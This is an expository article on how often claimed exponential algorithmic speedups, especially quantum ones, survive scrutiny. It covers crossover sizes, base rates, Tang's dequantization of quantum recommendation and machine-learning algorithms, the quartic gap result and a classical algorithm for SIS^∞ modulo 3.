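# How often claimed exponential algorithmic speedups survive scrutiny, and what that means for forecasting

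## What an exponential speedup claim says, and how it can fail

Computer scientists rate algorithms by how fast the number of steps grows as the problem gets bigger. An algorithm offers an exponential speedup when its running time grows polynomially with problem size, or at least far more slowly than that of its best rival, which grows exponentially. Researchers have announced such speedups for factoring large numbers, simulating molecules, training machine-learning models and solving logic puzzles. Peter Shor's 1994 quantum algorithm for factoring has kept its speedup for three decades. Other speedups vanished when someone found a fast method for an ordinary computer, and a few are mathematically proven but will probably never make a real computation faster.

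How often each of these happens matters to anyone who has to judge a new announcement before others have checked it. AI forecasters now have to do this because AI laboratories announce their own algorithmic results, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did for a famous logic problem in October 2026.

### Growth rates

The size of a problem, n, might be the number of digits in a number to factor or the number of on/off switches in a logic puzzle. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its step count stays below some fixed power of n, such as n^3. It runs in exponential time if the count grows by a constant factor each time n goes up by one, as 2^n does. Trying every setting of n switches, for example, takes 2^n tries. At n = 50, n^3 is 125,000 and 2^n is about 10^15. At one microsecond per step, that many steps would take an eighth of a second and 35.7 years respectively, according to a table from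 Michael Garey and David Johnson's 1979 textbook, reproduced in the University of Victoria's *Understanding Time Complexity*.

Faster hardware does little about this, and no plausible series of chip improvements would match the gain from replacing a 2^n method with an n^3 one. By the same textbook's figures, a machine 1,000 times faster lets an n^3 method solve problems ten times as large in an hour, but with a 2^n method n can grow by only about 10, whatever it was before.

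Between the two lies subexponential growth, where the exponent still rises with n but more slowly than n itself. (The term has more than one formal definition; this is the looser one.) The best classical factoring method, meaning the best for an ordinary, non-quantum computer, belongs here. A simple example is 2^√n:

| n | n^3 | 2^√n | 2^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8,000 | 22 | about 10^6 |
| 50 | 125,000 | 134 | about 10^15 |
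| 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,024 | about 10^30 |
| 1,000 | 10^9 | 3.3 × 10^9 | about 10^301 |

The subexponential method is the fastest of the three at n = 100 but slower than the n^3 method by n = 1,000. Growth rates only determine which method is fastest once n is large enough, and the problem sizes people care about may be smaller than that.

People use "exponential speedup" loosely. *Necessity of Superposition of Macroscopically Distinct States for Quantum Computational Speedup* (2010) applies the term when a problem takes polynomial time on a quantum computer and more than polynomial time on a classical one. Shor's algorithm qualifies if no polynomial-time classical factoring method exists, even though the classical methods it beats are already subexponential. The Deutsch–Jozsa algorithm, an early quantum algorithm, does not qualify. Its apparent speedup disappears if the classical computer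 may use randomness and occasionally err, because it can then solve the problem in polynomial time.

### What the speedup is measured against

Rønnow, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Defining and detecting quantum speedup*, define the speedup at problem size N as S(N) = C(N)/Q(N), the classical time divided by the quantum time. C(N) is harder to determine than Q(N), because the claimant already has the quantum algorithm but must choose a classical one to compare it with. Ideally, there is a proof that no classical algorithm can beat a certain time. Usually, claimants use the best algorithm available, but the consensus on which is best can change over time and differ between communities. Where there is no consensus, they compare against a specific classical algorithm. Rønnow and colleagues call the result a "potential" speedup and warn that anyone can produce one by choosing a poor classical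 algorithm, and that it may not last.

Most claims compare a new algorithm with the best known rival, because it is so hard to prove a limit on what every possible algorithm can do. Such limits have been proven for easier problems. According to *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026), about half of the problems in one dataset already have algorithms whose growth rate cannot be improved. Almost no such limits have been proven for the hard problems where an exponential speedup would be a major result. Aaronson (2022) explains in *How Much Structure Is Needed for Huge Quantum Speedups?* that this is a weakness of complexity theory in general. A strong enough lower bound on the steps needed to solve certain logic puzzles would settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

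So even the exponential speedup for factoring is not guaranteed. *Synergies Between Operations Research and Quantum Information Science* (2023) acknowledges that exponentially faster classical methods might exist. The evidence against them is that cryptographers have looked for decades, with a great deal of money at stake, and found none. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) count this as strong evidence in *The vast world of quantum advantage*, which seems right, though one paper could overturn it.

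Researchers can also prove a speedup by assuming a widely believed conjecture, but the proof then depends on the conjecture being true. *Quantum algorithms* (2023), a survey of applications, put the best classical time for the general logic problem SAT at nearly 2^n, based on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that no method does much better than trying every setting of the variables. That hypothesis and its weaker relative, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, were refuted in October 2026, so the 2^n figure can no longer serve as the baseline for measuring speedups.

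Proofs of exponential gaps are plentiful in one setting, the query model, also called the black-box or oracle model. In this model, an algorithm learns about its input only by querying a box that computes some function f, and only the queries are counted. Simon's problem is the classic case. The box takes a string of n bits and returns another, and the task is to find a secret string s such that f gives the same output for x and for x with s added bit by bit.

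A classical algorithm has to find two inputs with the same output, since the difference between them is s. With q questions it has about q²/2 pairs to compare, and each pair has roughly a 1 in 2^n chance of matching, so a match becomes likely only when q approaches 2^(n/2). Simon's quantum algorithm needs a number of questions proportional to n. For n = 100, the classical algorithm needs about 10^15 questions and the quantum algorithm a few hundred. No later discovery can close this gap, because the classical lower bound is a theorem.

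But the theorem covers only the game as defined. Someone who can read the program inside the box may find s without asking any questions. Aaronson noted in 2022 that nobody knew a concrete version of Simon's problem, with a real program in place of the box, that an ordinary computer could not solve easily. The query model is still a useful guide in practice, since Simon's algorithm gave Shor the idea for his factoring algorithm.

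### Why quantum computers, and only for some problems

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, and describing the state of n qubits takes 2^n numbers, called amplitudes, one for each string of n bits. Measuring the qubits returns only one string, with probability equal to the squared size of its amplitude, so a computer that simply tried all answers at once would return a random one. A useful quantum algorithm makes the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up, and its designer has to arrange this without knowing which answer is right. Some problems contain a pattern that makes this possible. Factoring, for example, involves a repeating sequence that Shor's algorithm exploits. Searching an unsorted list has no such pattern, and a 1994 theorem shows that a quantum computer needs about √N queries to search N items. Searching 2^n possibilities therefore still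 takes about 2^(n/2) queries, which is only a quadratic speedup. Exponential speedups look likely for factoring and some related problems in algebra, and for simulating quantum physics and chemistry. Even there, *A Primer on Quantum Machine Learning* (Chang and Cerezo, 2025) notes that the speedup assumes ordinary computers cannot efficiently solve everything that quantum computers can, which nobody has proved.

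### Correct, unmatched, usable

A claimed speedup can survive scrutiny in three senses. It is correct if the stated result holds, unmatched if no competing algorithm has eliminated the advantage, and usable if the gain appears at problem sizes someone can run.

A speedup claim can be wrong because of an error in a proof or in a measurement, and measurement errors can be harder to spot. Rønnow and colleagues demonstrated this by constructing a false speedup. They compared two search programs, simulated annealing and simulated quantum annealing, both running on ordinary hardware, and ran the second for 10,000 sweeps at every problem size. Small problems needed far fewer sweeps, so the second program's running time started high and rose slowly, and its apparent advantage grew with problem size as a real speedup would. When they tuned the number of sweeps for each size, simulated quantum annealing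 did increasingly worse than simulated annealing as problems grew. Differences in hardware can also create a false speedup. The D-Wave device they tested used more qubits on larger problems while the classical program stayed on one processor, so they divided the apparent speedup by the problem size, N, to remove the effect of the extra hardware.

A correct claim can still lose its exponential advantage if the quantum and classical algorithms did not start with the same access to the input. Huang and colleagues give an example in which Alice can quickly load vectors with 2^n entries into quantum states, then use those states to estimate the inner product of two vectors (a measure of how far they point the same way) in polynomial time. Bob can only fetch entries from ordinary memory, and reading them all would take him exponentially long. He matches her by importance sampling, which means drawing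 entries at random, with large ones more likely to come up, and averaging. A technique of this kind overturned the exponential claim for quantum recommendation systems. The time needed to load data can also eliminate a speedup directly. In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) estimate that even under optimistic assumptions, a future quantum computer would take in data 10,000 times more slowly than one existing chip. They conclude that an exponential gain in linear algebra disappears if the machine has to load the matrix from classical data or read out the whole solution.

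A speedup claim can also fail because the competing classical method improves. LaRose (2024), in *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage*, calls advantage a "moving target" for this reason. In experiments, according to *Quantum Technologies* (2026), a surviving claim holds only for a fixed task, accuracy, noise model and classical machine. A change in any of these can reverse the result even if the quantum experiment stays the same.

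### Crossover size

A correct and unmatched speedup may still be useless, because growth rates leave out constants. Suppose a new method takes 10^30 × n steps and the old one takes 2^n. At n = 106 the old method still takes slightly fewer steps, 8.1 × 10^31 against 1.06 × 10^32. At n = 107 the old method takes 1.6 × 10^32 steps and the new one takes 1.07 × 10^32. The crossover size, at which the asymptotically faster algorithm starts to take fewer steps, is therefore 107.

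Although n = 107 is a reachable problem size, a computer doing 10^18 steps a second would need more than three million years to finish either calculation. A usable method needs a crossover at both a tolerable size and a tolerable running time, which Hoefler and colleagues limit to a few weeks.

A large constant factor does little to delay a true exponential speedup. Hoefler and colleagues put a future quantum computer's disadvantage at more than a factor of 10^10 per operation. A method that takes 10^10 times n steps becomes faster than one that takes 2^n steps at n = 39, when both need a few hundred billion steps, which an ordinary processor can do in minutes. The same disadvantage makes a quadratic speedup impractical. If the classical machine needs X² evaluations of some function and the quantum one needs X, the quantum machine starts to win only when X passes 10^10. Hoefler and colleagues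 find that reaching this crossover takes several months even if each evaluation is a single arithmetic operation.

Constants matter most when the new method is only just subexponential. A running time of 2^(Cn/√(ln n)), where ln is the natural logarithm and C is a constant, beats 2^n once √(ln n) exceeds C, or n exceeds e^(C²). That threshold is about 8,000 for C = 3 and about 10^43 for C = 10. Majdoddin (2026) notes in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* that an asymptotic bound of this type gives no information about any particular input size until someone works out the constants. Dias and Lima (2026) worked them out for OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*. They found that when the number of rules per variable is limited (bounded density), the proof guarantees no gain on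 any input that anyone could write down.

Many crossovers occur at input sizes that are easy to reach. In the benchmarks of *Fast Multiplication of Large Integers* (2015), Karatsuba's method for multiplying large numbers overtakes the school method at about 460 decimal digits. However, many of the matrix multiplication algorithms with the best growth rates remain theoretical because their hidden constants are so large, as *Sparsifying the Operators of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2020) notes. Both examples are polynomial improvements, but crossovers are calculated the same way for exponential ones. For one scheme of quantum-assisted machine-learning training, *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (2026) puts the crossover beyond practical limits at present, but says real savings are possible if hardware and software improve.

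The computer scientist Richard Lipton calls correct algorithms that nobody will run "galactic", and his post *Galactic Algorithms* defends them. These algorithms can disprove a conjectured limit, and their techniques often turn up later in practical algorithms.

### Base rates

A base rate is the share of similar past cases that had a given outcome, used as a starting probability for the next case. Its usefulness depends on how the cases and outcomes are defined. *The Impact of Approximation* summarizes an earlier study of 113 algorithm problems, in which 14% have seen dramatic improvements in running time and around half have seen very little. Those figures are a reasonable starting point for estimating whether a given problem will ever get a much faster algorithm. They would be a poor guide to whether an announced algorithm is correct, because the study counted problems, not failed announcements.

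The definition of "survive" can change a base rate just as much. LaRose listed eleven claims of quantum advantage, meaning that a quantum device performed a defined task faster than any classical computer supposedly could. By 2024, classical computers had simulated two of the experiments faster than the quantum devices ran them. Four more looked likely to be beaten by a classical computer achievable in the near future, two had drawn serious challenges, and three had drawn none. The survival rate is 9 in 11 if only an actual faster simulation counts as defeat, 5 in 11 if a likely one does too, and 3 in 11 if any serious challenge does.

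All of those figures concern whether a claim is unmatched. Nobody doubts that the devices ran, but a better classical simulation could match them. The matrix multiplication methods with the best growth rates instead have secure proofs but constants too large for practical use, so an average over the two groups would describe neither. A correct proof stays correct, but an unmatched speedup may be matched in any year, and an unusable method may become usable if someone improves its constants. Forecasting when a new algorithm will break a cipher requires all three levels, while judging whether AI systems can now find new mathematics requires only a correct proof, however large the crossover size.

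## Quantum speedups that came from assumptions about the input

Between 2008 and 2016, researchers proposed quantum algorithms with exponential speedups for various machine-learning tasks. Many of those speedups are no longer exponential, although the algorithms still work as described. The algorithms assumed a fast way to load data into a quantum computer. A classical computer with an equally fast way to sample the same data can do many of the same tasks in only polynomially more time.

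### The linear-systems algorithm

Many of these algorithms build on one for linear equations. The problem is to find the vector x for which Ax = b, where A is a known N × N matrix and b a known vector of N numbers. Writing out x takes N steps. *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, 2008) gives an algorithm that can take fewer than N steps because it instead produces a quantum state whose amplitudes are proportional to the entries of x. The user then measures an overall feature of that state, such as how much of x's weight falls on a given set of entries.

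The algorithm starts with b stored as a quantum state of only log N qubits (30 for a billion entries). Phase estimation, a standard quantum routine, splits this state into the eigenvectors of A, the directions in which A only stretches or shrinks, and records each stretching factor. The algorithm then divides each piece by its factor, which undoes the effect of A, turning the state for b into the state for x. The division succeeds only with some probability, so the computer repeats the process until it works.

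If the matrix A has at most s nonzero entries per row, the quantum algorithm takes about log(N) × s²κ²/ε steps, where ε is the error and κ is the condition number. The condition number is the ratio of A's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, and it grows as A gets closer to having no inverse. A standard classical algorithm, the conjugate gradient method, takes about N × s√κ × log(1/ε) steps on suitable matrices. With a billion unknowns, ten nonzero entries per row, κ = 100 and an error of 1%, these formulas give 3 × 10^9 quantum steps and 5 × 10^11 classical ones, ignoring constant factors. At κ = 10,000 the classical method takes fewer steps, 5 × 10^12 compared with 3 × 10^13 for the quantum algorithm.

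The gain is exponential only if κ and 1/ε are no larger than some power of log N. A must also be sparse, meaning mostly zeros, with entries that are quick to compute, and there must be a fast way to prepare b as a quantum state. Recovering all of x requires at least N runs of the algorithm, which takes at least as long as writing out the N entries of x.

Where all of this holds, there is strong reason to think that no classical algorithm can keep up. Harrow and colleagues showed how to rewrite any quantum computation with n qubits and T operations as a sparse linear system with about 2^n × κ unknowns and a condition number proportional to T. A classical algorithm that solved such systems in time polynomial in log N, κ and 1/ε could therefore simulate every quantum computer efficiently. Complexity theorists call such a problem BQP-complete, meaning it is as hard as anything a quantum computer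 can do in polynomial time. The speedup is thus about as safe as the belief that classical computers can't efficiently simulate quantum ones. However, the proof uses sparse systems built to imitate quantum circuits, and it doesn't show whether real data have that structure.

### Kerenidis and Prakash's recommendation algorithm

The machine-learning algorithms that followed mostly had the same conditions. Kerenidis and Prakash (2016), in *Quantum Recommendation Systems*, warned readers to check what such algorithms assume about the input, and whether they solve the original problem or a weaker one whose answer stays in a quantum state. They then chose a task that avoided both difficulties.

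A shop recommends products to its users. It has m users and n products, perhaps 100 million and one million, and a matrix records how much each user values each product. Most entries are unknown, so to fill them in, the recommendation system assumes that users fall into a small number of types. If every user exactly matched one of k types, the matrix would have at most k different rows, so its rank (the number of independent rows) would be at most k. Real users differ somewhat from their types, so the matrix is only close to one of rank k.

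Classical systems used this assumption to reconstruct the matrix. They computed the k main patterns in the known ratings, called singular vectors, and projected each user's row onto them. Computing the patterns took time polynomial in m and n, and each recommendation then took about nk steps. Kerenidis and Prakash observed that the shop needs only one good product from the user's predicted row, so it can draw a product at random with probability proportional to the square of its predicted value. Their quantum algorithm prepares the user's known ratings as a quantum state, projects it onto the main patterns, and measures the result. The measurement returns a product with that probability, in time polynomial in k and log(mn).

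They also specified how to store the ratings so that a quantum computer could load them fast. Adding a rating takes time polylogarithmic in m and n (a power of the logarithm), and the memory needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of ratings. The algorithm doesn't need a sparse matrix or a small condition number, and its output is what the shop wants. No known classical method was nearly as fast, and the result became one of the strongest candidates for a practical exponential speedup in machine learning.

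### The same data structure for a classical computer

Ewin Tang tried to prove that no classical algorithm could match the quantum algorithm for recommendation systems. The attempts failed, and Tang (2018) instead published a classical algorithm in *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems*. LaRose dates the quantum algorithm to 29 March 2016 and the classical one to 10 July 2018, a little over two years later.

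Kerenidis and Prakash's quantum algorithm could not have run in polylogarithmic time without their data structure for loading the input. Preparing an arbitrary vector of length n as a quantum state otherwise takes at least about √n steps, even for a quantum computer that can look up entries in superposition. The data structure is a binary tree in which each leaf holds the square of one entry of the vector, along with the entry's sign, and each node above holds the sum of the two nodes below it. For the vector (3, 4), the leaves hold 9 and 16 and the top holds 25.

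A classical computer can use the same tree to draw entries at random. It starts at the top and goes left or right with probability proportional to the number stored on each side, until it reaches a leaf. For (3, 4), it draws the first entry with probability 9/25 and the second with probability 16/25. Each draw from a vector of a million entries takes about 20 left-or-right choices. The draws follow the same distribution that a quantum computer would get by loading the vector and measuring it immediately. Sampling-and-query access means being able to make these draws, read any entry, and look up the vector's length, |x|.

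A computer that can only read entries needs about n look-ups to find one huge entry hidden among n small ones, but one that can sample entries with probability proportional to their squares will almost certainly find it in a few draws. Earlier comparisons had built this sampling ability into the quantum computer's loading step but had given the classical computer no equivalent. Tang proposed that, in future comparisons, anyone who assumes fast state preparation for the quantum computer should also assume this kind of sampling for the classical one.

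### Estimating an inner product by sampling

Tang's algorithm rests on importance sampling, the method by which Bob matched Alice in Huang and colleagues' example. The inner product of x and y is the sum of x_i × y_i over all i. With sampling-and-query access to x and the ability to read entries of y, a computer can estimate it as follows. Draw i with probability x_i²/|x|², then output

Z = y_i × |x|²/x_i.

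The average of Z is the sum over i of the probability times the output:

Σ (x_i²/|x|²) × (y_i|x|²/x_i) = Σ x_i y_i,

which is the inner product. The average of Z² is

Σ (x_i²/|x|²) × (y_i²|x|⁴/x_i²) = |x|² Σ y_i² = |x|²|y|².

The variance of Z is the average of Z² minus the square of the average of Z, so it is at most |x|²|y|². The number of entries does not appear in this bound.

With x = (3, 4) and y = (1, 2), the inner product is 3 + 8 = 11. The computer draws i = 1 with probability 0.36 and outputs 1 × 25/3 = 8.33, or draws i = 2 with probability 0.64 and outputs 2 × 25/4 = 12.5. The average output is 0.36 × 8.33 + 0.64 × 12.5 = 3 + 8 = 11. The average of Z² is 25 × 5 = 125, matching the formula. The variance is 125 − 121 = 4, so a single draw is typically off by about 2.

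Averaging r draws divides the variance by r. To estimate the inner product to within 1% of |x||y|, Tang's analysis uses 45,000 draws per average, and each average has at most a 2/9 chance of a larger error. Taking the median of enough averages makes this chance as small as one wants. About 42 averages bring it below one in a thousand, which takes 1.9 million draws whether the vectors have ten million entries or ten trillion. Because the error bound is a fraction of |x||y|, it is large compared with the inner product when the vectors are nearly perpendicular. A quantum computer can reach an error of ε in about 1/ε steps, a quadratic speedup over the roughly 1/ε² steps this method needs.

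### From inner products to a recommendation

To recommend a product to a user, Tang's algorithm first samples q rows of the ratings matrix, favouring those with large entries, and then q columns in the same way. The resulting q × q table is small because q depends on the rank and the accuracy, but not on the number of users or products. Frieze, Kannan and Vempala showed in 1998 that the main patterns of such a table closely describe those of the full matrix.

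The algorithm then uses the method above to estimate the inner product between the user's row and each of the q sampled rows. It converts these estimates into q weights with some arithmetic on small matrices. The user's predicted row is the sum of the sampled rows, each multiplied by its weight. Because this row has a million entries, the algorithm never writes it out and instead draws a product from it by rejection sampling.

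Suppose the predicted row is the sum of (3, 4) and (4, −3), which is (7, 1). The algorithm should return entry 1 with probability 49/50 and entry 2 with probability 1/50. It picks one of the two rows at random, since they are equally long, and draws an entry from it, so each entry comes up half the time. It then computes that entry of the sum, squares it, and divides by twice the sum of the squares of the two numbers added. This gives 49/(2 × 25) = 0.98 for entry 1 and 1/(2 × 25) = 0.02 for entry 2. The algorithm keeps the draw with that probability and otherwise starts again. It keeps half of all draws, and 98% of those are entry 1. The procedure slows down when the rows nearly cancel, because almost every draw is then rejected.

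The bound on the running time of Tang's classical algorithm depends on m and n only through log(mn), as the quantum algorithm's does. Kerenidis and Prakash's algorithm is still correct, but only polynomially faster. On paper, the two still differ exponentially in their dependence on ε, because the quantum algorithm's running time depends on log(1/ε) and the classical one's on a power of 1/ε. Tang showed that this makes no difference to the quality of the recommendations.

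Leaving out some other factors, the polynomial bound is (k/ε)^12, which is 10^24 at k = 10 and ε = 0.1. The full matrix for 100 million users and a million products has 10^14 entries, so a computer could read all of it ten billion times in 10^24 steps. Tang called direct use of the algorithm infeasible in practice, but expected better techniques to lower the exponents.

### Other algorithms that lost their speedups

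*Quantum-inspired classical algorithms for principal component analysis and supervised clustering* (Tang, 2018) applied the same tools to two more quantum algorithms, both by Seth Lloyd, Masoud Mohseni and Patrick Rebentrost. One of them assigns a data point to a cluster by estimating its distance from the cluster's average. The squared distance can be written as an inner product, so the estimator alone is enough to match the quantum algorithm. The quantum time is proportional to Z/ε and the classical time to Z²/ε², where Z depends on the typical squared length of the data points. The claim of an exponential speedup had stood for five years, although the quantum algorithm, in Tang's words, "appears to have no 'inherently quantum' steps".

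The other algorithm, from *Quantum principal component analysis* (2013), finds the directions in which a data set varies most. Tang matched it for data stored as ordinary numbers. But the 2013 paper was mainly about analysing an unknown quantum state from many copies of it, and there the speedup has held. *Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* (2021) proves that predicting a property of the state's main component takes exponentially many copies if they are measured one at a time, but only a constant number if they are stored in a quantum memory and processed together.

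*Sampling-based sublinear low-rank matrix arithmetic framework for dequantizing quantum machine learning* (Chia, Gilyén and colleagues, 2019) then replaced the case-by-case work with a general method for dequantizing quantum algorithms, which means finding classical algorithms that match them up to a polynomial factor. It showed that a computer with slightly relaxed sampling-and-query access to two matrices can get the same kind of access to an approximation of their product by sampling a small number of rows. The variance argument is the one above with matrices in place of vectors. The same kind of access is available for sums, products and many functions of matrices, so a classical computer can follow a quantum algorithm step by step. The method covers nearly all of quantum linear algebra when the data are stored in a quantum-readable memory (QRAM) like the tree above.

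The method matched quantum algorithms for low-rank linear systems, which include regression, for support vector machines (a way of sorting data into two classes), and for semidefinite programs (a broad class of optimisation problems). In many cases it was also much faster than the earlier classical replies. The powers of 1/ε in the running times show how much room there was:

| Problem | Power of 1/ε in the earlier classical algorithm | Power in Chia and colleagues' version |
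|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 12 | 6 |
| Principal component analysis | 12 | 6 |
| Low-rank linear systems | 6 | 6 |
| Clustering | 2 | 2 |
| Semidefinite programs | 92 | 46 |

For recommendations at k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the new bound lies between 10^9 and 10^14 steps, depending on how evenly the weight of the matrix is spread over its k main patterns. For semidefinite programs, an error of 0.1 still contributes a factor of 10^46.

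These are worst-case bounds, and programs often do better. Arrazola, Delgado and colleagues (2019), in *Quantum-inspired algorithms in practice*, tested implementations of the classical algorithms for recommendations and linear systems on tasks that included recommending films and choosing investment portfolios. The programs beat their theoretical bounds but performed well only when the matrix had low rank, a low condition number and a very large size. Practical data sets are often sparse and have high rank. *Fast and Practical Quantum-Inspired Classical Algorithms for Solving Linear Systems* (2023) still described the degree of the polynomials as prohibitive for practical use.

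None of this makes the exponential claims true. A claim that no classical algorithm can come within a polynomial factor is false once someone proves that one does, even if nobody ever runs it. For someone deciding whether to build a quantum recommendation system, however, the relevant comparison was with ordinary classical systems, because Tang's algorithm as first published was not competitive.

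### Problems that escape, wholly or in part

Defenders of quantum linear algebra usually reply that many important matrices are beyond the reach of the sampling method. Its running time grows as a power of the ratio ρ = |A|_F/|A|, where |A|_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and |A| is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. If a few patterns dominate the matrix, ρ is small. If the matrix has full rank and all its patterns matter equally, as in the N × N identity matrix, ρ is about √N, so the running time grows as a power of N. Quantum algorithms that load the matrix from QRAM also slow down as ρ grows, but those that use sparsity, such as the one by Harrow and colleagues, do not.

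The reply is correct but incomplete. Tang expected BQP-complete problems such as sparse matrix inversion to resist dequantization, and thought most other quantum machine-learning algorithms were highly vulnerable to it. But an exponential speedup on a sparse, full-rank matrix has other conditions too, and Chia and colleagues note that typical data sets do not have a condition number as small as it requires. They mention topological data analysis, which describes the shape of a data set through features such as holes, as one attempt to get a more than polynomial speedup despite these limits. In 2019 it was still a candidate, and their method had not matched the quantum algorithm.

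The quantum speedup for estimating ground-state energy, the lowest energy a physical system can have, depends on how precise the answer has to be. Chemists and physicists want this number, and calculating it has long been a leading use for quantum computers. The usual set-up scales the total energy to lie between −1 and 1 and supplies a guiding state, an initial guess that overlaps with the true ground state. Sevag Gharibian and François Le Gall showed that if the allowed error ε shrinks as one over a polynomial in the number of particles, the problem is BQP-complete. If ε stays constant as the system grows, a classical computer with sampling-and-query access to the guiding state can solve it efficiently.

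The classical running time is again very large for an algorithm described as efficient. *Tensor Network Formulation of Dequantized Algorithms for Ground State Energy Estimation* (Manabe, Sugimoto and Fujii, 2025) gives it as roughly 2^((8+k)/ε), where k is the number of particles that interact at once and ε is the allowed error. For pairs of particles and ε = 0.1, which the researchers call "extremely coarse", that is 2^100, or about 10^30. They replaced the random sampling with tensor networks, a compressed way of storing quantum states that works well when the particles are not too strongly entangled, and ran the method on systems of up to 100 qubits. They reached high precision for a chain of magnetic spins but not for a two-dimensional grid of them, where the compression was no longer good enough. Their experiments put the boundary between problems for classical computers and problems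 for quantum computers at a particular precision for a particular system, which is more useful to a forecaster than a general statement about whether the speedup is exponential.

### The quartic gap

For low-rank data in QRAM, the size of the remaining polynomial gap between quantum and classical algorithms stayed open until October 2026. At a fixed condition number and accuracy, quantum algorithms need about ρ look-ups in the data. The classical count fell to about ρ^6 and then, through three separate analyses, to about ρ^4. A further drop to ρ² would have left only a quadratic quantum advantage.

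Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues proved in *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (2026) that it cannot. They constructed linear systems for which any classical algorithm with sampling-and-query access needs at least about ρ^4/log ρ look-ups to sample from the solution, while a quantum algorithm can do it with about ρ quantum look-ups. Earlier lower bounds for such systems reached only ρ².

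Their matrices contain an n × n block of entries that all have the same known size and differ only in sign. Sampling entries in proportion to their squares reveals nothing about the signs, and each look-up reveals at most one. The team arranged the system so that a third of the solution's entries each depend on a weighted sum of all n² signs. Until a classical algorithm has seen about n²/log n signs, its best guess for every one of these sums stays close to zero and its samples are noticeably wrong, so even the best classical method is hardly better than reading every entry. Since ρ² is proportional to n in this construction, n² is proportional to ρ^4. A quantum computer can query all the signs in superposition and needs only about √n look-ups.

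The same gap holds for regression, several matrix functions and sampling from the main principal component. It is a worst-case result about sampling from an output vector, and estimating a single number can be far easier. For example, one can state the largest eigenvalue of the team's own principal-component matrices to within 0.01 without looking at the data.

The proof also resolves a doubt about Tang's rule for fair comparisons. For some learning tasks, a classical computer with sampling-and-query access is exponentially faster than a quantum computer that receives only copies of the corresponding quantum state, so the rule may sometimes favor the classical computer. Chakrabarti and colleagues gave both computers the same stored data and let the quantum one query it in superposition.

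OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol found the central lower bound, and the team used both that model and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to extend the result to other tasks. The team reports that the models' first proofs were hard even for experts to follow, that much of the work was rewriting them, and that team members then verified all the results independently.

Hoefler and colleagues put quantum hardware's disadvantage at 10^10 per operation, which makes a quadratic speedup impractical and is why a fourth-power gap matters. Against a classical method that needs ρ^4 look-ups, counting each as one operation, the quantum method becomes faster at ρ of about 2,150. The classical machine then needs about 2 × 10^13 look-ups, which take six hours at a billion a second. In practice the crossover would come at a larger ρ, because quantum memory has heavy overheads. For matrices like those in the proof, that memory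 would also have to hold on the order of 10^13 numbers.

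## Quantum speedups lost to a better classical algorithm

Tang matched the quantum recommendation algorithm by giving the classical computer the same access to the data. For other quantum speedups, both computers already start from the same ordinary list of numbers and the quantum algorithm works as described, so confidence in the speedup depends on how thoroughly people have searched for a fast classical method.

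### A subset that sums to zero

Given m vectors of n entries each, where every entry is 0, 1 or 2, the task is to find a nonempty subset that sums to the zero vector modulo 3. Mathematicians proved in the late 1960s that such a subset always exists when m is greater than 2n, but the original proof relied on an exponential-time algorithm. With n = 100 and 201 vectors, there are 2^201 subsets to try. Extra vectors make the task easier because they add solutions, so the question is how many vectors a polynomial-time algorithm needs.

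*Quantum Algorithms for Variants of Average-Case Lattice Problems via Filtering* (Chen, Liu and Zhandry, 2021) gave a quantum algorithm that needs on the order of n² random vectors. Its main subject was a broader problem, the short integer solution problem in the infinity norm (SIS^∞), in which a prime q replaces 3. The task is to find coefficients, not all zero and none larger in size than a bound s, that make the weighted sum of the vectors zero modulo q. If s is q/2, every coefficient is allowed, and Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for linear equations, finds a solution from n + 1 vectors. The problem gets harder as s shrinks. The security of Dilithium, a signature scheme that the US standards agency NIST selected to withstand quantum computers, relies on the hardness of versions with a small s and few vectors.

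The quantum algorithm tries to prepare a superposition of all valid solutions and then measure it. An earlier technique by Oded Regev reduces this to a decoding problem, which is to recover a hidden vector u from noisy quantum states. There is one state for each input vector a, and it depends on the inner product a·u. For each a, Chen and colleagues guess a value y and make a measurement with an outcome that is impossible if a·u = y. When that outcome occurs, they can rule out y, a method they call filtering.

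Modulo 3, ruling out one value of a·u leaves two, y₁ and y₂, so (a·u − y₁)(a·u − y₂) = 0. This equation is quadratic in the entries of u, but it becomes linear if each product of two entries is treated as a separate unknown. There are about n²/2 such products, so the algorithm needs about n² vectors before Gaussian elimination can solve the system.

They knew of no polynomial-time algorithm, quantum or classical, for this range of SIS^∞. The result also stood out because the problem has little obvious structure and the technique differed from those behind earlier exponential speedups.

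### The classical replacement

Four years later, Kothari, O'Donnell and Wu's *No exponential quantum speedup for SIS^∞ anymore* (2025) gave classical algorithms for every problem in this family that Chen and colleagues had solved. The modulo 3 algorithm is short enough to give in full.

Any n + 1 of the vectors are linearly dependent, so Gaussian elimination finds a combination of them that equals zero, with coefficients 1, −1 and 0. Let u be the sum of the vectors with coefficient 1 and u′ the sum of those with coefficient −1. Then u = u′. Adding all the vectors in both sums gives u + u′ = 2u, which is −u modulo 3, so both u and −u are sums of subsets of the batch.

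Repeating this with n + 1 separate batches gives vectors u₁, …, uₙ₊₁. These are also linearly dependent, so some combination with coefficients 1, −1 and 0, not all 0, equals zero. Replacing each uᵢ or −uᵢ in it with the matching subset of its batch gives a subset of the original vectors that sums to zero.

For n = 2 the method uses nine vectors. Suppose the first batch is (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), the second contains (1,0) twice, and the third contains (0,1) twice. Since (1,0) + (0,1) − (1,1) = 0, u₁ is (1,1). In the second batch u₂ is (1,0), and −u₂ is the sum of both copies modulo 3. In the same way, u₃ is (0,1). Then u₁ − u₂ − u₃ = 0, and the subset is (1,1), (1,0), (1,0), (0,1), (0,1), which sums to (3,3), or zero modulo 3.

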